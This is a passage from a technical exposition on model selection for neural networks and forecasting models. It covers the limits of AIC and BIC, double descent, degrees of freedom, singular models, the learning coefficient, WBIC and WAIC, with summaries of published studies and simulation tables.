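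This result weakens the case for the criteria, but financial series are a hard test. If nothing in the past predicts the next return, the candidates' forecasts differ mainly because of estimation error and luck, and no selection method can find a good one. *Implementing statistical criteria to select return forecasting models* (1999) reports a similar failure for stock returns in several countries. The criteria selected models that seemed to predict returns within the sample, but even the best had no forecasting power outside it. The relationships may also have changed between the sample and the forecast period.

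Kuan and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates Using Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, chose networks by a different score, predictive stochastic complexity. This score, which is Rissanen's predictive least squares applied to a network, is the average squared error of one-step forecasts, each made with weights estimated only from earlier data. It has no explicit penalty for extra weights, because useless weights already make these forecasts worse.

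Kuan and Liu used predictive stochastic complexity partly to save time. BIC would have required a full nonlinear least-squares fit of every candidate network. Predictive stochastic complexity normally requires such a fit at every date, but Kuan and Liu used an algorithm that updates the weights slightly after each observation, so one pass through the data was enough to score a network. Lehtokangas and colleagues (1996) also found, in *Predictive Minimum Description Length Criterion for Time Series Modeling with Neural Networks*, that a closely related score took half as long to compute as cross-validation and selected networks of similar complexity.

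Kuan and Liu used 1,245 daily values of five currencies against the US dollar, from 1980 to 1985. For each currency, they compared 30 ordinary networks with one to six lags and two to six hidden nodes. They did the same for 30 recurrent networks, which feed the values of their hidden nodes back in at the next date. They held back the last 50, 100 or 150 days for testing.

None of the selected networks had a squared error significantly different from that of a random walk. But for four of the five currencies, many of them predicted the direction of the next day's change correctly about 60 per cent of the time, significantly more often than a coin toss. This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the three test periods overlap and the paper reports many networks for each currency. From 36 linear ARMA models (combinations of lags and past errors), BIC selected the random walk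 for every currency, and none of the networks significantly beat that choice on squared error.

Kuan and Liu then refitted the selected networks by ordinary nonlinear least squares, which uses the training data more efficiently, but the forecasts did not generally improve. For one German mark network, the closer fit raised the squared forecast error from 0.597 to 0.792, even though the network had 1,144 training observations for only 21 weights.

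These four forecasting studies cover 18 series, most of them short or nearly unpredictable. Each network was trained on the history of one series or a few related ones, without the penalties on large weights and other safeguards that later became common. The studies are good evidence that an in-sample score can be a very poor guide to how well a small network forecasts, but not that networks forecast badly in general. They also can't show whether a criterion picked the right network, because nobody knows which network is right for a real series.

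### When BIC does work for small networks

McInerney and Burke (2024), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, generated data from a known network with three inputs, three hidden nodes and 16 weights, then added ten irrelevant inputs. Their procedure starts with all 13 inputs and uses BIC to choose the number of hidden nodes. It then drops inputs one at a time while BIC improves, and finally tries small changes to the inputs and the number of hidden nodes. It fits each candidate network from five random starting points and keeps the best fit.

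They ran the same search once with AIC and once with squared error on a separate validation set, and repeated each 1,000 times. Test error in the table is the median squared error on data that no method had used.

| n | Criterion | Median weights | Correct network found | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | AIC | 144 | 0% | 2.29 |
| 250 | BIC | 16 | 43% | 0.86 |
| 250 | Validation error | 27 | 1% | 1.30 |
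| 500 | AIC | 144 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 500 | BIC | 16 | 85% | 0.53 |
| 500 | Validation error | 37 | 0% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | AIC | 141 | 0% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | BIC | 16 | 99% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | Validation error | 34 | 0% | 0.57 |

The networks chosen by BIC were smaller than those chosen by validation error and forecast at least as well, even though the validation method had 20 per cent more data. With 1,000 observations, the difference in test error had almost disappeared. Results were similar when the inputs were correlated. BIC's networks also had lower test errors than the largest network trained with either of two common safeguards, a penalty on large weights or stopping the training early.

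The networks selected by AIC had about nine times too many weights at every sample size. A shortage of data can't fully explain this, because with 1,000 observations there were seven for each of the 141 weights. AIC's penalty is based on the assumption that a useless parameter raises twice the log-likelihood by 1 on average. A useless hidden node can probably raise it by more than this per weight, because fitting can adjust the node's input weights to produce whatever pattern best matches the noise.

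The result depends heavily on finding good fits. In samples of 1,000 observations, BIC chose the correct network 38 per cent of the time with one random start, compared with 99 per cent with five. With 250 observations, ten starts raised the figure from 43 to 68 per cent. Local minima like those Faraway and Chatfield found can therefore spoil the choice of network as well as its score, although enough restarts largely solve the problem at this size. Replacing the number of weights with an effective number of parameters made the choices worse.

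These simulations also favour BIC by design, since the true model is small and among the candidates. McInerney and Burke ran another in which the data came from an equation with a squared term and a product of three inputs, which no small network reproduces exactly. With 250 observations, BIC typically chose a network with 11 weights, which had a test error of 2.12, compared with 0.73 for a regression that included the right kinds of terms. With 1,000 observations, BIC chose 57 weights, and the network's error was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the regression. BIC had chosen too few weights in the small sample, as theory would predict when no candidate is correct. The paper doesn't give AIC's results for this case, where AIC should have its best chance.

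On real data, the procedure reduced a network that predicted the prices of 625 Airbnb listings near Dublin from 111 weights to 11, and roughly halved the squared error on listings held out for testing. An exhaustive search found two networks with slightly lower BIC, by 4.4 and 2.7 points, but they predicted prices about as well as the one the procedure chose.

All of these tests used independent observations rather than time series. The networks had a single hidden layer, and the fitting routine could search thoroughly for the best weights. In the main simulation, selecting the nodes and then dropping the ten irrelevant inputs takes about 490 fits, before the final adjustments. With 1,000 observations, the search typically took less than a minute on a laptop. McInerney and Burke expect larger networks and datasets to need a different search, and possibly changes to suit the training methods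 that large networks use.

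## Why counting parameters stops measuring complexity

AIC and BIC use k, the number of parameters, to measure how closely a model can follow the noise in its training data. This measure is exact for a linear regression fitted by least squares. For a neural network, k can be a hundred times too high, and for some small networks it is too low.

### A million weights and ten thousand observations

Suppose a forecaster fits a ten-parameter model and a network with 1,000,000 weights to the same 10,000 observations, assuming normal errors. The network's AIC penalty is almost 2,000,000 points higher. Since the fit term is n ln(SSE/n), the network's ln(SSE/n) must be about 200 lower for the two AIC scores to be equal, which means its error variance must be smaller by a factor of about e²⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁸⁶. For BIC, the factor is about 10⁴⁰⁰.

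AICc has the opposite problem, because its penalty becomes a reward when k is larger than n − 1. Here the total penalty, 2kn/(n − k − 1), is a reward of about 20,200 points. A model with k = n would get a far larger reward, 200 million points, even though models of about that size often forecast worst.

AIC and BIC also can't rank interpolating models, which fit their training data exactly, because an SSE of zero gives them all a score of minus infinity. On a real computer, rounding keeps the SSE slightly above zero. If the network's errors are a ten-millionth the size of the ten-parameter model's, which is roughly the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, its fit term is lower by about 322,000 points. The network would then have the lower, and so better, AIC only if it had fewer than about 161,000 weights. That cut-off depends on the computer's precision, not on how well the network forecasts.

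When a model gives probabilities to categories, the log-likelihood can't rise above zero, so a large enough penalty outweighs any improvement in fit. For 50,000 images of handwritten digits, giving each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 makes −2 ln L̂ about 230,000. A network that is certain and correct about every image reduces it to zero, but its AIC would still be worse than that of guessing if it had more than about 115,000 weights.

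### Double descent

In the simulated autoregressions described earlier, error on new data rose with each useless lag. But the error can fall again if a model keeps growing until it has many more parameters than observations. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. Test error first falls, then peaks near the point where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again.

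Linear regression shows how this can happen. With more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If the p predictors are independent and standard normal, noise in the training data adds this much to the expected squared error on new data:

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1

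σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

For small p, the first formula is close to the estimation cost of (p/n)σ² given earlier. With 100 observations, the values are:

| Predictors | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error, in units of σ² | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When p is close to n, there is little choice among exact fits, and passing through every noisy value usually takes huge coefficients. With 1,000 predictors there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution, spreads the noise over many tiny coefficients whose effects mostly cancel on new data. The formulas cover only the error from noise, but the minimum-norm solution also shrinks the estimates of the true coefficients, so a regression with 1,000 predictors may still forecast badly.

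A model with more parameters than observations can forecast better than smaller ones. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) fitted regressions with 1 to 300 predictors to 100 observations from a nonlinear process, and the most accurate one had more predictors than observations. *Gibbs-based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Wornell and Bu, 2024) ran a similar experiment with random nonlinear functions of the inputs as predictors. Test error fell a second time as the number of predictors grew, and neither AIC nor BIC followed that fall.

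Double descent is less regular in neural networks. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trained an image-recognition network at many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The test loss showed double descent, but the share of misclassified images did so only after they gave 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also describes double descent as strongest when training labels are noisy.

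Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent matters little in practice. Suitable regularisation (any technique that restrains the fit) is expected to remove it, and studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. Enlarging a network therefore won't necessarily produce a peak in test error. But a penalty proportional to k is still wrong if test error keeps falling as weights are added.

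### Why a trained network isn't a maximum likelihood fit

AIC's penalty of 2k assumes that the modeller only minimised the training loss, but people who train networks usually do something different. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, typically when the error on a separate validation set stops improving.

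In linear regression, we can calculate how weight decay and early stopping change the effective number of parameters. We first rotate the predictors so that they are uncorrelated, and write sⱼ for the curvature of the loss along direction j. Least squares fits each direction completely. Weight decay of strength λ fits only a share sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ) of it, and gradient descent from zero with step size η, stopped after t steps, fits a share 1 − (1 − ηsⱼ)ᵗ. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these shares over all directions.

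Suppose ηs is 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. After 50 steps, gradient descent has fitted 99.5 per cent of the first direction and 4.9 per cent of the second, so the two coefficients count as about 1.04 parameters. *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models* (Rahmouni, 2026) gives the general rule for linear methods. If the fitted values are ŷ = Sy, where the matrix S doesn't depend on y, the effective number of parameters is the trace of S.

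The training algorithm limits complexity even without weight decay or early stopping, because it determines which exact fit the model reaches. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero always ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients are always such a sum, and only one exact fit has that form. Neural networks have no equally simple rule. Maddox and colleagues suggest that in larger networks, solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights take up more of the weight space, so training is more likely to find one. Training the same network on the same data with different algorithms could therefore produce models of different complexity, although k is the same.

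### Degrees of freedom

Statisticians have a measure of complexity that takes the whole fitting procedure into account. The degrees of freedom of a fitted model are

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where yᵢ is an observed value, ŷᵢ is its fitted value and σ² is the noise variance. If chance variation in an observation pulls its fitted value along, the model is following noise. Bradley Efron proved that for new outcomes at the same inputs,

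expected squared error = expected training error + 2σ² df/n

Patil and colleagues point out that this holds for any fitting method. Least squares with p predictors has exactly p degrees of freedom, so counting parameters works there.

For an interpolating model, ŷᵢ equals yᵢ, so df is exactly n. If the million-weight network fits its 10,000 observations exactly, it has 10,000 degrees of freedom, a hundredth of its parameter count. Every other exact fit also has 10,000, including those that swing wildly between the training points, because the formula measures error at the training inputs. A forecaster's next inputs will be new. DelSole and Tippett showed that the derivation of AICc has the same weakness.

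Patil and colleagues propose measuring a model's complexity on new inputs by the number of predictors at which ordinary least squares would have the same gap between training error and error on new data. In their example with 100 observations, this number fell as they added predictors beyond 100. Calculating it requires an estimate of the error on new data, so it can't replace a test, though it helps explain the test's result.

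Jianming Ye's generalised degrees of freedom, from 1998, measure sensitivity directly:

GDF = Σ ∂E(ŷᵢ)/∂μᵢ

where μᵢ is the mean of yᵢ. To estimate this, one changes the observed outcomes slightly, refits the model and records how far the fitted values move. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapted the method to yes-or-no outcomes, which they changed by flipping a tenth of them at a time. They trained small networks on 200 outcomes that had no connection with the inputs. The table shows their estimates for networks with ten hidden nodes.

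| Inputs | Weights | GDF, weight decay 0.01 | GDF, weight decay 0.05 | GDF, weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes-or-no | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39.1 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178.4 | 143.3 | 116.4 |

The same 41 weights can act like anything from about 3 to 39 parameters. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so training can adjust only four fitted values, however many weights the network has. With eight continuous inputs, the network has more degrees of freedom than weights.

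These simulations also support the earlier explanation of why AIC chose such large networks in McInerney and Burke's tests. If each weight behaved like an ordinary useless parameter, the 101-weight network would raise twice the log-likelihood by about 100 over a constant-only model. With the weakest weight decay, the average increase was 219. The network's log-likelihood was about 404 higher on the training data than in cross-validation, roughly four times AIC's allowance of 101.

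Zhou and Landsittel prefer GDF to the cross-validation figure because it is much more stable and doesn't depend on the likelihood being correct. For forecasting, though, the cross-validation gap is closer to what AIC's penalty is supposed to estimate, and GDF was less than half that gap here. GDF also requires a lot of computation. With their default settings, one estimate for 200 observations takes 1,000 refits.

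Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated degrees of freedom with much less computation. They train a network once on the original labels and once on labels with tiny random changes, using the same random seed, and compare the outputs. On 5,000 artificial observations, networks with one to four hidden layers had roughly one degree of freedom per 100 parameters. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. Weight decay sharply reduced the degrees of freedom on every dataset, while the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off nodes during training, depended on the data.

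Gao and Jojic's smallest example is a nine-parameter network that learns whether two binary inputs differ. It had four degrees of freedom, which they attribute to symmetries among the weights. A simpler explanation is that two binary inputs have only four combinations, as in the first row of the table above.

Gao and Jojic then replaced k in AIC with the estimated degrees of freedom and ranked networks of different widths and depths on the artificial data and two image datasets. The rank correlation between this corrected AIC and five-fold cross-validation error was at least 0.985 on all three datasets. For plain AIC it was between −0.67 and −0.95, so the best networks tended to be ranked last. The corrected AIC chose the same network as cross-validation every time and needed two training runs instead of five.

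This is the best result for an AIC-type score in this section, but it comes from classification with independent observations, and the score was judged against cross-validation rather than a separate test set. Zhou and Landsittel's results also show that the ratio of 100 parameters to one degree of freedom doesn't hold for other networks.

### Effective dimensionality

Another approach looks at the curvature of the training loss around the fitted weights. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature in k perpendicular directions. For a chosen constant z above zero, the effective dimensionality is

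N = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

A direction with high curvature, where the data determine the weights precisely, counts as almost 1, and a direction with hardly any curvature counts as almost 0. With z = 1, a four-parameter model with eigenvalues of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.001 has an effective dimensionality of about 2.0. The formula has the same form as the shares for weight decay. David MacKay used it for neural networks in the early 1990s.

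Maddox and colleagues calculated effective dimensionality for their image network from the 100 largest eigenvalues, using only training data. Once the network was wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, both effective dimensionality and test loss fell as width increased further. They also varied the depth of another network and found that, among models with almost no training loss, lower effective dimensionality went with lower test loss. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also presents effective dimensionality as tracking the second descent, for both an image network and a linear model.

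Maddox and colleagues recommend effective dimensionality only for comparing models with similar, low training loss. The models must also use the same parameterisation, because rescaling a network's weights can change its effective dimensionality without changing its forecasts.

Researchers disagree about effective dimensionality in linear regression. Maddox and colleagues report that it followed test error with 200 observations and a growing number of predictors. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, say that it can't explain double descent in this setting, because it doesn't fall when p rises above n. They are right if z is fixed and nothing is rescaled, because adding a predictor can't lower any of the n largest eigenvalues, so the sum can't fall. The decline that Maddox and colleagues found probably depends on how they scaled the problem.

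### Recovering the U-shaped curve

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent plots combine two ways of enlarging a model. They repeated Belkin's experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression, mainly on 10,000 images of handwritten digits.

A decision tree sorts observations into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each. In the tree experiment, the parameter count first rose because a single tree got more leaves. Once the tree couldn't grow any further, the count rose because the model averaged more trees. Test error began its second fall exactly when the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak in test error by switching earlier. They also tested boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. There, too, the second fall began when the experiment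 stopped adding rounds of boosting and started averaging separate models.

The switch in linear regression is harder to see. Up to p = n, each new predictor adds a fitted coefficient. Beyond that, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to least squares on n combinations of the predictors, so extra predictors improve the combinations without adding fitted coefficients. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of combinations and the number of extra predictors separately, the error curve for each was ordinary, with no second descent.

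They then measured complexity on new inputs. All three kinds of model forecast with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, ŷ(x) = Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training outcomes, times the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over the new inputs. For example, if every forecast averages five training outcomes equally, the effective number is n/5. Past the switch, the effective number fell as the parameter count rose. Plotting test error against the effective number turned all three double descent curves back into U-shapes.

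Calculating the measure requires new inputs but not their outcomes, so Curth and colleagues suggest replacing k with it in model selection. It helped identify good models in a trial on boosted models that all fitted the training data exactly, although Curth and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal. They left neural networks to future work.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this measure rules out double descent by construction, because its definition is tied to the error on new data. They have a point, since if the weights sᵢ don't depend on the outcomes, σ² Σ sᵢ(x)² is exactly the part of a forecast's expected squared error that comes from noise in the training data. Plotting error against one of its own components makes a simple curve more likely.

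Their own measure compares how a model responds to different inputs. For a network, they take the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at two inputs and calculate the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Complexity is one minus the average squared cosine over pairs of inputs. It is low when adjusting the forecast for one input also changes the forecasts for the others. Since the gradients change during training, the final measure is an average over the training steps, in which steps that reduced the loss more count more.

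With this measure, double descent remained for random forests and for regression on random features, two of the cases in which Curth and colleagues had removed it. It disappeared for boosting and neural networks, where the largest models were less complex than some smaller ones. Allerbo and Schön also found that in Belkin's experiment on handwritten digits, the smaller networks started from already trained weights and the larger ones from random weights. The second descent began exactly at that change, so model size may not have caused it.

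The disagreement is partly about what "complexity" should mean, but it doesn't make the parameter count k a good measure of it. In all of these experiments, some models with many more parameters forecast better than smaller ones, and a penalty that rises with k shifts the choice toward models that forecast worse.

### What counts as an observation

The number of observations, n, can be as unclear as the number of parameters. Suppose a firm has ten years of monthly sales for 1,000 products and trains one network on all of them. The network reads 24 months and forecasts the next 12, so each series of 120 values contains 85 windows of 36 months, most of which overlap. The table shows five possible values of n and what each would imply under normal errors.

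| Unit of observation | n | Weights that a 1% cut in squared error pays for under AIC | BIC penalty per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors in all windows | 1,020,000 | 5,100 | 13.8 |
| Distinct values forecast | 96,000 | 480 | 11.5 |
| Windows | 85,000 | 430 | 11.4 |
| Products | 1,000 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Months forecast | 96 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The choice of n affects BIC's penalty only moderately, but n multiplies the fit term in both AIC and BIC. Adding 2,000 weights to a network to cut its squared error by 1 per cent would look worthwhile under the first definition of n but far from worthwhile under the others.

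The first row is the easiest to rule out, because a likelihood includes each value once, given the values before it, and most values here are targets in 12 different windows. The second row is reasonable if the products are independent, but a recession or a holiday affects many products in the same month, which makes their errors move together. If all the products moved in perfect step, 1,000 series would contain no more information than one, and the last row would be right. Real collections of series fall between these two cases, and where they fall varies.

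Pesaran and colleagues corrected for overlapping forecasts in linear regressions by replacing k with a trace. To do the same for a neural network, a forecaster would have to estimate how the gradients of all the weights are correlated across months and products. Training on the same data many times adds terms to the running total of the loss but doesn't add observations.

### Losses without a likelihood

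Squared error and absolute error correspond to normal and Laplace likelihoods, but some training losses don't correspond to any likelihood. For a loss to be minus the logarithm of a density, up to an additive constant, e^(−loss) must integrate over all possible outcomes to a finite value that doesn't depend on the forecast.

Symmetric percentage error, |y − f|/(|y| + |f|), fails this test because it never exceeds 1. This keeps e^(−loss) above 0.36 however far the outcome is from the forecast, so its integral over all outcomes is infinite. Networks that forecast several quantiles at once, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, often minimise the sum of one loss per quantile. The integral for that sum is finite, but it changes with the distance between the forecast quantiles, so minimising the sum isn't maximum likelihood for the corresponding density.

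Assuming that such a network's errors are normal doesn't rescue AIC, because the weights don't maximise the normal likelihood.

Rescaling the data causes a similar problem. A forecaster may divide each series by its own average so that large and small products can share a network. To compare the network's likelihood with that of a model for the original sales, she has to convert it to the original units, as with a model of log sales. She also has to decide whether the 1,000 averages count as parameters, a question Faraway and Chatfield could not settle for a network with 13 weights.

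## When many parameter values give the same forecasts

AIC and BIC both assume that the expected loss has one best parameter value and rises in every direction away from it. Statisticians call models that meet this assumption regular and models that violate it singular. Many neural networks are singular because a whole line or surface of weight values gives exactly the same forecasts. More data doesn't solve the problem, so the criteria can fail even for a small network with thousands of observations per weight. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives a version of BIC that works for many singular models but takes far more computation.

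### Three ways to change the weights but not the forecasts

The earlier network has 16 inputs, 8 hidden nodes and 145 weights. Swapping two hidden nodes, along with all their weights, leaves the forecast unchanged because the output node only adds up their contributions. If the nodes use the S-shaped function tanh, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a node also leaves the forecast unchanged. At least 8! × 2⁸ sets of weights, or about 10.3 million, therefore give the same forecasts.

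These copies cause little trouble for AIC or BIC because they are normally isolated points, and the loss can still rise in every direction from each of them. Training ends near one copy, and AIC's derivation applies there. The marginal likelihood integrates over 10.3 million identical peaks instead of one, which adds 16.1 to its logarithm regardless of n. BIC already omits such constants.

Problems for AIC and BIC start when a continuous range of parameter values fits the data equally well. If a hidden node has an output weight of zero, its 17 input weights can take any values without affecting the forecast. If two nodes have identical input weights, the forecast depends only on the sum of their output weights. Both situations arise when a network has more nodes than it needs.

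In some networks, a continuous range of weights gives the same forecasts even when every node is useful. The ReLU function, a popular choice, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU node and halving its output weight therefore gives the same forecasts, as does scaling by any other positive factor and its inverse. With 8 such nodes, there are at least 8 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the forecasts.

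Whether a tanh network is singular in this harmful sense depends on the process that generated the data. If every node is needed to represent that process, the best weights are typically isolated copies, and BIC's penalty is about right in large samples. This may help explain why BIC did so well in McInerney and Burke's simulations. The correct network in those simulations had no spare nodes, and the excessive penalty on larger networks only made BIC less likely to select them.

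### Where the derivations fail

The expected loss has no curvature along a flat direction, so the matrix H has no inverse. AIC's derivation uses H⁻¹ to calculate how far the estimate is from the best value. With a flat direction, the estimate doesn't settle at any one point as n grows, and its distribution is not approximately normal. TIC fails too, since its penalty contains H⁻¹. BIC's derivation approximates the peak of the likelihood with a normal curve, but a ridge of equal fits doesn't have that shape. Laplace's formula divides by the square root of the determinant of H, which is zero there, so it would give an infinite marginal likelihood.

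If the equal fits form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it, BIC should count only the perpendicular directions, as *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains. The ReLU network would then count as having 137 parameters instead of 145, if rescaling produced its only flat directions. This correction doesn't work where surfaces of equal fits cross.

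Flat directions don't necessarily make k too large for AIC, because fitting can adjust a useless node's free input weights to match the noise. If the node could act as any one of ten unrelated predictors, choosing the best one would raise twice the log-likelihood by about 3.8 on average, compared with 1 for a predictor chosen in advance. Watanabe notes that fitting a singular model typically raises the log-likelihood by much more than the k/2 expected in a regular model.

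### The smallest example

In the model y = abx + noise, a and b act like the input and output weights of a single hidden node. If x and the noise both have variance 1 and the true effect of x is zero, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by a²b²/2, which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The best-fitting parameter values therefore form two lines that cross at the origin, where the loss has no curvature in any direction.

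Suppose the prior is uniform over a and b between −1 and 1. The loss is within ε of its minimum when |ab| ≤ c, where c = √(2ε), and this region covers a fraction c(1 − ln c) of the square of possible (a, b) values. In the regular model y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, with two uncorrelated predictors that have no effect, the corresponding region is a disc that covers a fraction πε/2 of the square.

With ε = 1/1,000, the region covers 18 per cent of the square for the singular model and 0.16 per cent for the regular one. With ε = 1/100,000, it covers 2.9 per cent and 0.0016 per cent. A larger region of good fits means a higher marginal likelihood, and so a smaller penalty.

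For small ε, the singular model's share is roughly proportional to √ε × ln(1/ε). The values that matter for the marginal likelihood are those with ε of about 1/n, so the penalty on minus its logarithm is

½ ln n − ln ln n

On the same scale, BIC's penalty for the two parameters is ln n. The table compares these penalties with the exact penalty for this prior, calculated by replacing the average loss in the sample with its expected value. The WBIC column gives Watanabe's alternative to BIC, described below.

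| n | Exact penalty | ½ ln n − ln ln n | WBIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 2.35 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.80 | 13.82 |

With 1,000 observations, BIC's penalty makes a model without x about 1,000 times as probable as this model, while the exact penalty makes it only about 6 times as probable.

The penalty includes the extra term −ln ln n even though only the product ab affects the forecast. Writing the model as y = cx + noise, with c = ab, gives a regular model with one parameter, for which the penalty would usually be ½ ln n. But if a and b have even priors, the prior density of c rises without limit near zero. This breaks BIC's condition that the prior density be finite at the best value, and it produces the extra term. If the true product were 0.5 instead, the values of a and b that fit equally well would lie on curves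 that don't cross, and the penalty would be ½ ln n.

### The learning coefficient

The same reasoning applies to larger models. As ε shrinks, the share of parameter values whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum becomes proportional to

ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the example λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Watanabe gives the general formula for the marginal likelihood:

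−ln(marginal likelihood) = nR̂(θ*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a random term that doesn't grow with n

The first term is the total training loss at any of the best parameter values. In a regular model λ is k/2 and m is 1, which gives BIC's penalty. In a singular model λ is at most k/2 if the prior is positive at the best values, and it can be much smaller. Watanabe gives an example of a neural network with three parameters where λ is 3/4, half the value used in BIC.

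To calculate λ exactly, mathematicians change variables until the loss near its minimum becomes a product of powers, as a²b² already is. This is very hard in general, and they have exact values for only a few families of models. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm for two-parameter models whose loss is equivalent to a polynomial. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and found that adding layers can lower λ.

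Even with an exact formula, a forecaster would face a circular problem, because λ depends on the true process. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) gives the example of choosing the rank of a regression with several outcomes, which is equivalent to choosing the number of hidden nodes in a linear network. The correct penalty for each candidate depends on the true rank, which the modeller is trying to find. One approach, which Watanabe attributes to Mathias Drton, is to choose a model with BIC, treat it as true, calculate the penalties and choose again, repeating until the choice stops changing. The method requires exact coefficients for every combination of candidate and true model.

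### WBIC

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood without requiring λ. It uses a posterior distribution, which is the prior reweighted by how well each parameter value fits the data. The recipe is:

1. Set β = 1/ln n. Physicists would call β an inverse temperature.
2. Draw many parameter values with probability proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power β.
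3. Calculate the total training loss for each draw, and average the results.

With 1,000 observations, β is 0.145, so the data carry only about as much weight as 145 observations. The draws therefore spread out around the best fits, and their average loss shows how quickly the fit gets worse. At inverse temperature β, the average total loss exceeds the loss at the best values by about λ/β. When β is 1/ln n, this excess is about λ ln n, the main penalty in Watanabe's formula.

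WBIC doesn't reproduce the smaller term −(m − 1) ln ln n, as *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) discusses. In the two-parameter example with 1,000 observations, WBIC is therefore too high by 0.5, compared with 5.1 for BIC.

Watanabe tested WBIC on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one to six hidden nodes. The true network had three. The table gives averages over 100 samples of 500 observations each, and the last column shows the difference from the three-node network's WBIC.

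| Hidden nodes | Weights | k/2 | True λ | Estimated λ | Excess WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 17,828.7 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 | 3,017.9 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 | 16.6 |

WBIC chose three nodes in all 100 samples. But the smaller networks fit so badly that no reasonable criterion would choose them, and BIC penalises the larger ones even more heavily, by about 112 points for the last three nodes. The test shows that WBIC can measure the correct penalty, but it doesn't show that WBIC chooses better than BIC. Computing each WBIC value also took 250,000 sampling steps, even though the networks had at most 72 weights.

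In *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding*, Zhou, Ng and Zhang (2026) describe a case where BIC and WBIC disagree. They simulated 1,000 observations of five variables with hidden common causes, choosing parameter values that made one link in the true causal graph redundant. Over 30 samples, BIC favoured the graph without the link by 5.7 points on average, while the two graphs' WBIC scores were almost equal. The difference matters to a researcher who wants the true graph, but following BIC here would not worsen forecasts, because both graphs imply the same distribution for the data.

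### WAIC

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe published in 2010, is the counterpart of AIC. It estimates the expected loss on a new observation when the forecaster averages the model's predictive distributions over the ordinary posterior, with β = 1:

WAIC = average training loss of the averaged forecast + V/n

V is the variance of each observation's log-likelihood across the posterior draws, summed over all observations. If plausible parameter values give very different probabilities to the same observation, the data have not determined the forecast well, and the penalty is large. Flat directions add nothing to V, because moving along them leaves every probability unchanged. In a regular model that contains the true process, V is close to k on average in large samples, and WAIC agrees with AIC divided by 2n.

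The learning coefficient λ also determines how well the averaged forecast performs. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) explains that the forecast's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for the model by about λ/n. For y = abx + noise, this excess is 1/(2n), half that of an ordinary model with two parameters. Bayesian forecasts from singular models tend to beat maximum likelihood forecasts because averaging avoids the search for the shape that best matches the noise.

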